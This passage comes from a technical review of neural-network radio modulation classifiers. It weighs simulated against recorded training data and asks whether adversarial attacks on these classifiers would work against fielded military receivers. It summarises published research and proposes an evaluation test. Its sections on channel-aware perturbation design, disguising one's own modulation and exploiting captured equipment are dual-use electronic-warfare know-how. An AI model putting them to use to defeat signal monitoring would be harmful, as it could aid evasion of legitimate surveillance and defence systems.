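Scholl (2022), in *RF Signal Classification with Synthetic Training Data and its Real-World Performance*, also trained a network only on simulated signals but got much better results. The network identifies 20 types of shortwave transmission, including Morse code, radioteletype, weather-fax images and voice. For testing, he recorded about 135,000 real windows through an internet-connected receiver at the University of Twente. He chose different times of day, seasons and frequencies, and mostly different transmitters.

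To find out which impairments mattered, Scholl generated eleven training sets of 120,000 signals each. The first contained perfect signals, and each later set added an impairment or widened an earlier one. He trained five copies of a nine-layer convolutional network on each set and averaged their accuracy on the real recordings. Each effect in the table is therefore a gain or loss relative to a training set that already had the impairments in the rows above.

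| Impairment added to the training signals | Range | Effect on accuracy with real signals |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency offset | −250 to 250 Hz | Large gain |
| Phase offset | Any angle | Almost none |
| Sample-rate offset | 0, ±0.5% or ±1% | Slight gain at high SNR, slight loss at low SNR |
| White noise | SNR of 5 to 25 dB | Gain, even below 5 dB |
| Stronger white noise | SNR down to −15 dB | Further gain below 5 dB, small gain above |
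| Impulsive noise, as from lightning | Three degrees of spikiness | No clear gain |
| Receiver filter | From the signal's bandwidth to the full band | Large gain at low SNR |
| Fading | Three alternative sets of channels | Clear gain |

Training on perfect signals gave an accuracy of just over 40%, and the most complete training sets gave up to 95% at high SNR.

The frequency offsets were large. At Scholl's sample rate of 6 kHz, an offset of 250 Hz rotates the signal's phase through about 85 full cycles within one window of 2,048 samples and shifts the narrowest signals by several times their bandwidth.

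Scholl concludes that the network doesn't respond to absolute phase, but phase offsets may have seemed unimportant only because Scholl added them after the frequency offsets. A signal that rotates many times within a window already passes through every phase, so a random starting phase adds little. The experiment can't show whether the network would also ignore absolute phase without frequency offsets.

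An operator usually narrows the receiver filter around a signal before trying to identify it, so the noise in a real recording often fills only part of the sampled band. A network trained only with noise across the whole band was not trained on this pattern, and the difference is most visible when the noise is strong. RadioML's simulated signals also lack this partial-band noise.

Scholl simulated fading with a standard model of shortwave reception, in which two copies of the signal arrive at different times and each varies randomly in strength and phase. He tried the channel settings from two international standards and a third set with more extreme values, and all three gave very similar accuracy. A designer may therefore not need to know the exact channel in advance, as long as the training signals contain the right kind of fading.

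Part of this success is due to the task. Scholl's signal types have fixed symbol rates, and two types may use the same modulation at different rates, so symbol rate helps the classifier tell them apart. In modulation classification, the symbol rate is unknown and makes the task harder. None of the 20 types uses a dense QAM constellation. Scholl's networks did about eight times as well as guessing even when trained on perfect signals, while classifiers trained on Clark and colleagues' more varied simulated signals generally did no more than twice as well as guessing.

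The recordings also came from a single receiver, and Scholl used the same ones to compare all eleven training sets, so the best result may be slightly optimistic. But he used only simulated signals for training, and the test signals came from transmitters he didn't control, so the result is good evidence that a network trained on simulated signals can recognise received ones.

### What a small number of recordings adds

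O'Shea and colleagues retrained only the last layers of a simulation-trained network on 120,000 received windows, which raised its accuracy on received signals by about 10 points. Their best network scored 94% in simulation and 87% on received signals, presumably after this retraining, because no network exceeded 80% without it. Training a whole network on over a million recordings worked better, reaching 95.6%.

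Joly and colleagues retrained their whole RadioML network on between 0.1% and 100% of the ModForge training data, and compared it at each amount with a network that started from random weights. The RadioML network was always at least as accurate, and its advantage was clearest when there were few recordings. If each receiver contributed equally, 0.1% is about 1,900 windows, or some 80 per scheme. Training on RadioML therefore teaches a network something useful about received signals, even though it classifies them badly before retraining.

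The retrained network was tested on one of the four receivers, whose recordings were all kept out of training, so it couldn't succeed by learning that receiver's particular faults. But the test receiver was in the same room as the others, so the result doesn't show whether the network would work elsewhere without further recordings.

Clark and colleagues augmented their data by making ten copies of each recorded window with new SNRs, frequency offsets and sampling rates. For a fixed number of recordings, drawing the new values from the distribution measured at the site generally improved accuracy, while drawing them from an assumed range could reduce it. In the ten-class task, their fitted curves show the assumed range starting to help only at about 72,000 recordings per class, and then by only about 1.5 points.

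An altered copy was less useful than a new recording, but much faster to produce. The recordings took four months to collect, while each augmented set took two to four days to compute and had ten times as many windows.

The number of recordings needed is hard to estimate. For the ten-class task, one of Clark and colleagues' curves predicts 100% accuracy after 56 days of continuous recording. Another, which allows for diminishing returns, predicts that even 95% would take 1,093 days. Both extrapolate far beyond the data, so neither is reliable for planning.

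### Features that survive a change of settings

An engineer can give a network measurements that don't depend on the frequency offset, instead of training it on every possible offset. Snoap's thesis does this with cyclic cumulants.

Suppose a signal has a carrier offset f₀ and one symbol every T seconds. Multiplying n copies of it together, m of them with the sign of Q reversed, can produce tones at the frequencies

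α = (n − 2m) f₀ + k/T,

where k is any whole number. A cyclic cumulant is the strength of one such tone, after subtracting whatever products of fewer copies already account for. Which tones appear, and how strong they are, depends on the modulation and the pulse shape.

For example, squaring a BPSK signal produces a tone at twice its carrier offset. Squaring a QPSK signal produces no such tone, but raising it to the fourth power produces one at four times the offset. If the offset changes from 1% of the sample rate to 3%, the QPSK tone moves from 4% to 12% but keeps its strength. A receiver that first estimates f₀ and T can measure the tones at the right frequencies, so it obtains nearly the same measurements in both cases. The same change alters almost every raw I/Q sample.

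Snoap trained a capsule network on these features, which he estimated without knowing the signals' settings in advance. He tested it on CSPB.ML.2018 and CSPB.ML.2022. The I/Q capsule network had failed when trained on one of these datasets and tested on the other. The new network outperformed the I/Q networks, especially on signals from the dataset it hadn't trained on. It also outperformed a conventional classifier that compares measured cyclic cumulants with their theoretical values and uses no neural network.

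Much of the improvement must come from the features rather than the capsule design alone, because a capsule network working on I/Q samples scored only 27.9% and 26.2% on the same two datasets.

Snoap later built networks that take I/Q samples but whose first layers perform fixed mathematical operations. These layers square and cube the signal, then convert the results to frequency components, where a tone appears as a narrow peak. The final version outperformed the conventional classifier and did almost as well as the network trained on cyclic cumulants. A classifier can therefore start from raw samples and still work in new settings if its first layers make the right patterns easy to find.

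These results come from simulated signals of 32,768 samples, in which tones stand out from the noise much more clearly than in a RadioML window of 128 or 1,024 samples. CSPB.ML.2018 also has no fading or reflections, and Snoap notes that reflections affect classifiers based on cyclic cumulants. His results show that the features tolerate new frequency offsets and symbol rates, but not that they tolerate new channels.

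### Is simulation itself the problem?

Recorded training data can fail in the same way. In *The Importance of Being Earnest*, de Vrieze, Simić and Mähönen (2018) recorded 250,000 one-millisecond signal segments in an office at 5.75 GHz, covering five classes (BPSK, QPSK, 16-QAM, 64-QAM and OFDM). They classified the segments using twelve hand-made features and a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with flat boundaries. They left certain conditions out of the training recordings but kept them in the test.

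| Condition missing from the training recordings | Average accuracy with the condition included | Average accuracy with it missing |
|---|---|---|
| All SNRs except 10 dB | 97.9% | 63.1% |
| The type of radio used in the test | 97.8% | 93.2% to 93.6% |
| Another signal on the same frequency | 95.9% to 97.8% | 68.7% to 71.2% |

All the training signals here were real, and the classifier wasn't a neural network, yet accuracy still fell by up to 35 points. Switching between laboratory instruments and cheap software radios reduced accuracy the least. Interference reduced it much more. A classifier trained without interference scored about 40% when the wanted signal was 5 dB stronger than the interfering one, and between 94% and 98% when it was 20 dB stronger.

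De Vrieze and colleagues traced the losses to the twelve features, most of which change with the noise level, so a decision boundary that suits one SNR is wrong at another. Cumulants corrected for noise power stayed stable as the noise changed, but not when another signal was present, because the receiver had no estimate of the interfering signal's power. Hand-made features therefore generalise only across conditions their designer allowed for.

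Clark and colleagues' networks trained on field recordings did well on other recordings from the same site but poorly on simulated signals. This also suggests that simulation is not the only problem, since training on real data should otherwise have prepared the networks for the cleaner simulated signals too.

Whether a classifier recognises received signals therefore depends on whether its training signals include the conditions that change its input in use, rather than on whether they are synthetic. Scholl's experiment shows that synthetic training data can be sufficient, and the one by de Vrieze and colleagues shows that even real data can be inadequate.

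Adding variety to the simulated signals isn't always enough, or even helpful. Clark and colleagues varied three settings widely and still got poor results, probably because their simulation left out whole kinds of distortion. O'Shea and colleagues lost accuracy by simulating harsher distortions than their laboratory had. A simulator needs to include the right kinds of distortion, over ranges that suit the receiver.

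Snoap objects that signals can have infinitely many combinations of settings, so no dataset can cover them all. But a particular receiver encounters only a limited range of them. Its oscillator has a known tolerance, its filters pass a known band, and its operator may be able to estimate the symbol rate and resample the signal. Scholl's network had to handle only shortwave signals tuned to within a few hundred hertz. Snoap's objection is stronger for a receiver that searches a wide band for unknown transmitters, where features such as cyclic cumulants would be more useful.

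RadioML falls well short of this standard. The 2016 data have one symbol rate for all digital schemes and very small frequency offsets, and networks trained on the 2018 data did poorly on both independent datasets, CSPB.ML.2018 and ModForge. Better simulation would probably recover some of the loss, but Scholl's 95% does not indicate how much. None of these experiments trained a network on broadly varied simulated signals from RadioML's 24 schemes and then tested it on field recordings. Dense constellations such as 64-QAM and 256-QAM would be the hardest to classify in such a test, because modest hardware faults can hide the small differences between them.

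## Do the attack results carry over to fielded receivers?

An attack on a working receiver has to work despite the unfamiliar hardware and channels that cause classifiers to fail on received signals, and despite processing that experiments on stored samples skip. In simulations, some of this processing weakens the attacks without stopping them, and attackers who disguise their own signals lose less effectiveness than attackers who transmit from somewhere else. But none of the tests described below attacked a complete receiver, and the makers and users of military receivers publish little about how the receivers work.

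### From the antenna to the operator

Flowers and colleagues describe an eavesdropper that detects a signal, isolates it in time and frequency, and classifies it. A receiver for spectrum sensing or electronic warfare usually has further stages, because its operator wants to know who is transmitting as well as how. The table shows what happens at each stage of such a receiver to a perturbation that an attacker computed for one window and aligned to the exact sample.

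| Stage | What the receiver does | What happens to the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Wideband capture | Amplifies, filters and digitises a wide band | Arrives with a strength and phase that depend on its path |
| Detection | Finds signals and their start times | Falls at an unplanned position in the window |
| Channel isolation | Cuts out one signal and lowers the sample rate | Loses any power outside the signal's band and covers fewer samples |
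| Carrier and symbol-rate estimation | Corrects the tuning and resamples | Rotates and stretches along with the signal |
| Classification | Labels one window | Works only if the network errs as the attacker expects |
| Comparison with known emitters | Checks the label against bandwidth, symbol rate, location and habits | Changes few of these |
| Tracking | Combines labels from many windows | Has to succeed repeatedly |
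| Operator | Reviews the result and decides what to do | May be visible on a spectrum display |

Hardware can degrade a perturbation before the receiver processes the signal. Flowers and colleagues mention the transmitter's power amplifier, which can distort the perturbation, the receiver's filters, which remove out-of-band power, and the analog-to-digital converter, which rounds the signal to fixed steps. Rounding is probably the least serious. An ideal 12-bit converter adds rounding noise about 74 dB below a full-scale sine wave, and later filtering removes most of that noise. The noise would hide a weak perturbation only if a much stronger signal elsewhere in the band had made the receiver turn down its gain.

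The detector then sets where the window begins. A simple detector adds up the power in a frequency range and reports a signal when the total passes a threshold. A perturbation at a PSR of −10 dB raises that total by at most 0.4 dB, so it barely affects detection. But a high threshold delays the reported start, and Flowers and colleagues consider a time offset nearly certain. If an attacker keeps repeating a 128-sample perturbation and the window can begin anywhere, the two line up exactly in about one window in 128.

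*Joint Signal Detection and Automatic Modulation Classification via Deep Learning* (2024) describes an isolation stage that uses the detector's carrier estimate to shift the signal to zero frequency, then applies a low-pass filter before the neural network. On RadioML's digital signals, an ideal filter would weaken an evenly spread perturbation by about 8 dB. Lowering the sample rate from eight samples per symbol to four would also shorten a 128-sample perturbation pattern to 64 samples, so the classifier's window would hold two copies of it. An attacker would have to know the new rate to compute a pattern that fits.

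Estimates of the carrier and symbol rate are never exact, and the errors affect the classifier even when nobody attacks it. Hauser, Headley and Michaels found in 2017, according to Flowers and colleagues, that a network working on raw I/Q samples kept its accuracy only for frequency offsets within the range of its training data. An error in the sample rate makes the symbols longer or shorter than those the network learned, and in the extreme case of the RML22 tests this reduced the network to guessing.

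The practical lesson of *Real-World Considerations for Deep Learning in Spectrum Sensing* (Hauser, 2018) is that designers need to establish the largest errors their detector will make, and that setting these limits too high or too low has drawbacks. Networks also differ in how well they tolerate such errors. *Radio Modulation Classification Using Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2022) found that the existing IQNet-3 design withstood carrier frequency offsets and improved further when trained with them, while other existing networks could not handle them.

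Better correction doesn't necessarily protect the receiver, however. When attackers perturb their own signals, the receiver rotates the signal and the perturbation together. If a classifier f ignores rotation, then f(e^(jθ)x) = f(x) for any window x, and therefore

f(e^(jθ)(x + r)) = f(x + r)

for a perturbation r. A perturbation that works at one angle then works at every angle. Removing the frequency offset before classification has much the same effect, because it restores something close to the window the attacker designed. A separate transmitter benefits less. Correcting the victim's carrier leaves the angle between the victim's signal and the perturbation unchanged.

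The stages after classification use evidence that a perturbation hardly changes. A BPSK signal mislabeled as QPSK keeps its bandwidth, symbol rate, frequency and place of origin. The wrong label can also be informative. In one BPSK window that Flowers and colleagues examined at a PSR of −10 dB, the network still assigned the signal to the family of linear modulations, which includes PSK, PAM and QAM.

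Combining labels from several windows can make a receiver more or less accurate under attack, depending on how often the attack succeeds. Suppose a receiver labels 101 windows independently and reports the majority label. If an attack gives each window a 40% chance of receiving the same wrong label, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but at 60% it is right only about 2% of the time. Errors spread over several labels are easier to outvote, but Sahay and colleagues' attacks made their classifier label most signals as PAM4.

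Some receivers can't wait for many windows. *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, 2019) considers a reactive jammer, which senses a transmission and jams it before it ends. It targets BPSK because many packets start with a BPSK preamble, and corrupting the preamble loses the whole packet. A sender evades the jammer by making BPSK look like QPSK. Such a jammer has to act within one packet, with no tracking history and no operator, so results for single windows apply to it more directly than to an intelligence receiver that can record a signal for minutes.

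### What is public about learned classifiers in service

Public documents show that the US military pays for research on learned signal classifiers and tests them in exercises. The documents contain much less about routine use of these classifiers.

Flowers and colleagues note that the US defence research agency DARPA championed radio systems that learn from raw data. DARPA's work in this area includes the Radio Frequency Machine Learning Systems (RFMLS) programme. The US Army held a signal classification challenge in 2018, and the Army Research Office supported research on attacking these classifiers, including the study by Kim and colleagues described below. Programmes and competitions are evidence of official interest, but they don't show that soldiers use the resulting classifiers.

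The most specific account of a field trial comes from DeepSig, which sells the OmniSIG classifier. *Real Time RF Data Classification and Identification at PCC5* describes OmniSIG's use at Project Convergence Capstone 5, a US Army exercise. The company reports that OmniSIG classified signals in real time for electronic-warfare operators, and cites feedback from US Army Cyber that the software supported the classification and labelling of radio data. This is reasonable evidence that the Army tried the software outside a laboratory. But the account doesn't give the accuracy, error rate or number of signals, or mention any attempt to deceive the classifier. The longest endorsement comes from a retired Army officer whom the page identifies as affiliated with DeepSig.

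OmniSIG also has customers. DeepSig (2026) announced version 4.0 in July and made it available to existing users, whom it doesn't name. The new version uses a transformer as its default detection model and supports eight more receivers. The company claims better accuracy and speed but gives no figures, and it reports no robustness results. Daigle (2025) reports in *AI-enabled SIGINT products from DeepSig shown at this week's AOC 2025 show* that DeepSig demonstrated electronic warfare and signals intelligence products at a trade event in December, but the article relies on a company announcement.

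Public money also supports development. In October 2025, IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *InterDigital led consortium to advance wireless spectrum coexistence & sharing* reported that the US Department of War had awarded InterDigital a contract to research and demonstrate spectrum sharing between civil and military users. DeepSig and Virginia Tech belong to InterDigital's consortium. HigherGov's *5160IF2411*, a public grant record, describes a project to build OmniSIG into the radio units of commercial mobile networks, where it would monitor the spectrum and help manage interference. Neither source shows that the resulting equipment is in operation.

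Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn, especially about intercept receivers. Defence Blog's *US Army to update classified signals intercept capability* describes an Army contract through June 2031 to improve a classified system for intercepting telecommunications. The Army received one bid, and the article explains that only the system's developer, Domo Tactical Communications, has the technical knowledge to improve it meaningfully. The article doesn't mention learned classifiers, so it isn't evidence that the system contains one.

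Even for OmniSIG, DeepSig's public accounts leave out most of what an attacker or independent evaluator would want to know, including the form of the network's input, the window length, the training signals and the rule for combining labels. DeepSig advises against using its RadioML datasets with OmniSIG, so a network trained on RadioML is probably a poor substitute for the product.

### Attacks through a simulated channel

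In tests on stored samples, the perturbation reaches the classifier intact. Flowers and colleagues measured both this ideal case and a simulated transmission. In the ideal case, a single-step gradient attack at a PSR of −10 dB made a network trained on 2016.10A do worse than guessing. Ordinary jamming with Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power to cause the same drop in accuracy.

Flowers and colleagues simulated the transmission in GNU Radio, with the perturbation added to the sender's own signal. The simulation included noise, frequency offsets and time offsets, but no antennas. The attacker knew the network's weights. Because the sender also had to reach a friendly receiver, the researchers measured how much extra transmitter power would keep that receiver's bit error rate unchanged.

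| Signal | PSR | Eavesdropper's accuracy | Cost to the sender's own link |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | −8 dB | About 20% at an Es/N0 of 10 dB, near zero in low noise | About 2 dB more power |
| BPSK | −4 dB | About 0% | About 4 dB more power |
| QPSK | – | Below 20% | About 4 dB more power |
| 16-QAM | −4 dB | – | About 16% bit errors even without noise |

These perturbations are strong, with 16% of the signal's power at a PSR of −8 dB and 40% at −4 dB. An extra 4 dB requires two and a half times the transmitter power. For 8PSK, pushing the classifier's accuracy below 20% generally caused bit errors even without noise, so the sender would need error correction. For 16-QAM, attacks at −4 dB or stronger would often harm the friendly receiver more than the eavesdropper. The attacks used a single-step method because it needs little computation, and a stronger method that also took bit errors into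 account might need less power.

Small misalignments also helped the eavesdropper. At a PSR of −12 dB, a shift of four samples, or half a symbol, raised accuracy by 20%. Shifts beyond eight samples weakened the attack only slightly more. A frequency offset of only 0.1% of the sample rate, which the network had learned to tolerate on ordinary signals, raised accuracy on attacked signals by about 10%. Flowers and colleagues therefore suggest, as a defence, classifying several shifted versions of each signal and comparing the results. The extra computation would reduce the bandwidth a small receiver could monitor in real time.

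An attacker with a separate transmitter faces a harder problem. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) simulates this case with attacks on VT-CNN2 using 2016.10A, mostly at an SNR of 10 dB. The simulation places the attacker ten reference distances from the receiver and includes signal loss typical of a city, random shadowing and Rayleigh fading. It still synchronises the perturbation with the victim's signal.

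When the attacker ignored the path, accuracy at low PNRs stayed close to its level without an attack. Knowing the path restored the attack. If the path multiplies a sample by a complex number h, and the attacker wants the receiver to get a perturbation in the direction g, the attacker sends h*g, where h* is h with its phase reversed. The receiver gets

h · h*g = |h|²g.

The phase cancels, and most of the power goes where the path is strongest. Sending g/h instead would reproduce the intended shape exactly, but it puts most of the power where the path is weakest, and it did worse in the simulation.

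Kim and colleagues' simulation may exaggerate the failure of the attack that ignored the path. It gives each of the window's 128 samples its own fading value, which would scramble the perturbation's shape if the values were drawn independently. A real path between stationary radios changes little during one window and would mostly scale and rotate the whole perturbation. Random rotation is still a serious obstacle, but an attacker could slowly sweep the perturbation's phase. The perturbation would then arrive within 60 degrees of the best angle in about a third of the windows, where it would keep at least half of its effect, to a first approximation.

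An attacker who knows only the typical behaviour of the path can simulate many possible paths, compute a perturbation for each, and combine them. Kim and colleagues did this using the method Sadeghi and Larsson used to build their universal perturbation. They also found that a perturbation designed for the path to one receiver failed at another, so receivers in different places could expose an attack by comparing their labels. A single perturbation can fool several receivers, but the attacker has to account for the path to each one when designing it.

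Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*, drop the assumption of perfect timing. Their jammer repeats one waveform, computed over many windows, and doesn't have to line it up exactly with the victim's signal. To include reflections, they model the path as a filter h. The effect of transmitted sample m on received sample n is then h(n − m), so the chain rule gives the gradient for each transmitted sample:

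∂L/∂r(m) = Σ h(n − m) · ∂L/∂z(n), with the sum running over n.

Here r is the transmitted perturbation, z is the received signal and L is the quantity the attacker wants to change. For complex samples, the attacker applies the same rule to the real and imaginary parts. The attacker can extend the method through filtering, resampling and other differentiable processing if they know what the receiver does.

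Restuccia and colleagues tested their attacks on modulation classifiers using RadioML 2018.01A, and on networks that identify individual transmitters using recordings from 500 Wi-Fi devices and 500 aircraft. The attacker again had the weights, and the attacks reduced accuracy by up to a factor of three. The Wi-Fi and aircraft results suggest that an attacker may also be able to fool the stage that compares signals with known emitters, if that stage relies on a learned fingerprint of each transmitter's hardware.

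### Can other evidence expose the attack?

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller propose checking the network's output against the signal's peak-to-average power ratio, which can be computed without the network. This ratio is the signal's highest power divided by its mean power. Each modulation has a characteristic distribution of the ratio, and a perturbation changes that distribution. If the network classifies a signal as QPSK but the ratio doesn't fit QPSK, the receiver can run further tests.

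They tried the check on BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16-QAM signals from the 2018 RadioML data. Their classifier was almost 100% accurate on signals labelled 14 dB or higher, and a single-step attack lowered accuracy by 30 to 40% on average. They then used a statistical test to compare the ratios of clean and attacked windows. A small p-value means that a difference this large would rarely occur if the two sets were of the same kind.

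| Windows in each set | BPSK, clean against attacked | 16-QAM, clean against attacked | BPSK, clean against clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00003 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| 200 | 0.0000000015 | 0.014 | 0.99 |

With 50 windows, the test missed the attack on 16-QAM. It also found a suspicious difference between two clean sets of BPSK, which would be a false alarm in service. With 200 windows, it worked much better, but a reactive jammer can't collect that many before it has to act.

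Although the paper presents the attack as over-the-air, these figures come from stored data. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller argue that transmission should preserve the ratio because a channel affects high and low amplitudes alike. That holds when the signal travels along a single steady path. Reflections add delayed copies to the signal and can change its peaks, so the receiver would need reference values for each kind of channel.

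A receiver can also check the classifier's label by demodulating the signal. *Targeted Adversarial Examples Against RF Deep Classifiers* used recordings from the 2.4 GHz band to train a network to distinguish Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and ZigBee (a low-power protocol for sensors and household devices). At limited strength, attacks caused about as many errors on these recordings as on the study's other dataset, so the weakness is not confined to simulated signals. But the targeted attack that fooled the network did not fool a classical demodulator. A receiver that knows the protocol could therefore detect the error by trying to demodulate the signal according to each candidate label. It would have less to check with unknown or encrypted military waveforms.

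Newer work has mostly improved attacks and defences but kept the older kind of experiment. *Dual-Domain Constraints* assumes an eavesdropper that classifies a single captured signal sample with a pre-trained network, and tests on the simulated HisarMod2019.1 dataset. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues were still testing their defence on stored RadioML windows.

### How much of the weakness is likely to survive?

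The best argument that the attack results carry over to fielded receivers is that products such as OmniSIG use the same kinds of network as the research. Flowers and colleagues conclude that all learned radio systems probably have similar vulnerabilities when the attacker knows the weights. They extrapolate from experiments on one network design, but the results on transmitter identification and on recorded Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and ZigBee signals support their conclusion.

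An attacker might also learn the weights of a field receiver by capturing one. DeepSig says OmniSIG can run on platforms including rugged laptops, tactical radios and backpack sets. Armed forces lose equipment of this kind, and an opponent who recovered a working copy could compute gradients from it, or at least query it as often as needed.

A stolen copy might soon be out of date. *Signal Classification*, an application note from the vendor Epiq Solutions, claims that a non-programmer can retrain a DeepSig model with newly identified signals in under a day and distribute it quickly. But the retrained model would share most of its training data with the old one, so it might make many of the same errors. These tests didn't measure how well an old perturbation works after such an update.

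An attacker without a copy of the target classifier has to build a substitute. Hauser found that recordings from one transmitter and one receiver, with suitable alterations, could train classifiers that also worked with other radios. This makes a realistic substitute easier to train, but the attacker can't learn the target's window length or input format this way.

The attack is least likely to work when a separate transmitter has to fool a receiver that tracks signals over time. That attacker faces an unknown path, uncertain timing and changing data, and must cause consistent errors even though the receiver's other measurements contradict them. A sender who hides their own modulation avoids the path and timing problems, and the receiver's own corrections help them. The attack is most likely to work against a receiver that acts automatically on one learned label, such as a reactive jammer.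 Even then, the sender has to use more transmitter power or accept a lower data rate to disguise the signal.

### A test that would decide the matter

A convincing test would attack a complete receiver, with its detector, filters, tracking and display, and score the report that reaches the operator. The classifier should not have been trained on data from the transmitters, receiver unit or site used in the test. The attacker should prepare the perturbation on different hardware and send it through an antenna. One series of trials would add the perturbation to the sender's own signal, and another would send it from a separate transmitter without a shared clock.

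Each series needs comparisons at equal received power:

| Transmission | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Signal alone | The complete receiver's clean accuracy |
| Signal with Gaussian noise in the same band | The effect of ordinary jamming |
| Signal with the perturbation's samples in reverse order and the sign of Q flipped | The effect of the perturbation's spectrum without its designed shape |
| Signal with the perturbation | The effect of the full attack |

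Any added power can cause errors, so an adversarial attack must be compared with jamming by ordinary noise. The useful measure is how many decibels stronger the noise must be than the perturbation to do equal harm. In Flowers and colleagues' ideal case the difference was 8 dB, which in free space would let an attacker with the same transmitter work from two and a half times as far away as a noise jammer. If the advantage shrinks to 1 or 2 dB in a complete receiver, an attacker might as well transmit noise, which requires no knowledge of the network.

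Researchers should measure power at the receiver's antenna and within the signal's band, so that neither noise labels nor filters distort the comparison. They should repeat the test for attackers with the current weights, with an older version, and with only public information. When senders disguise their own signals, the test should hold total transmitted power constant and also report bit errors at the friendly receiver.

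The number of separate transmissions matters more than the number of windows, because windows from one transmission share the same path and hardware. Distinguishing a 50% error rate from a 60% one would take roughly 390 transmissions per condition, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A laboratory could run this test with a commercial receiver and software radios, without classified equipment. If the attack clearly outperformed the jamming baseline, the result would refute the claim that ordinary receiver processing is enough protection. A failed attack would be weaker evidence of safety, since a more capable attacker might still succeed.
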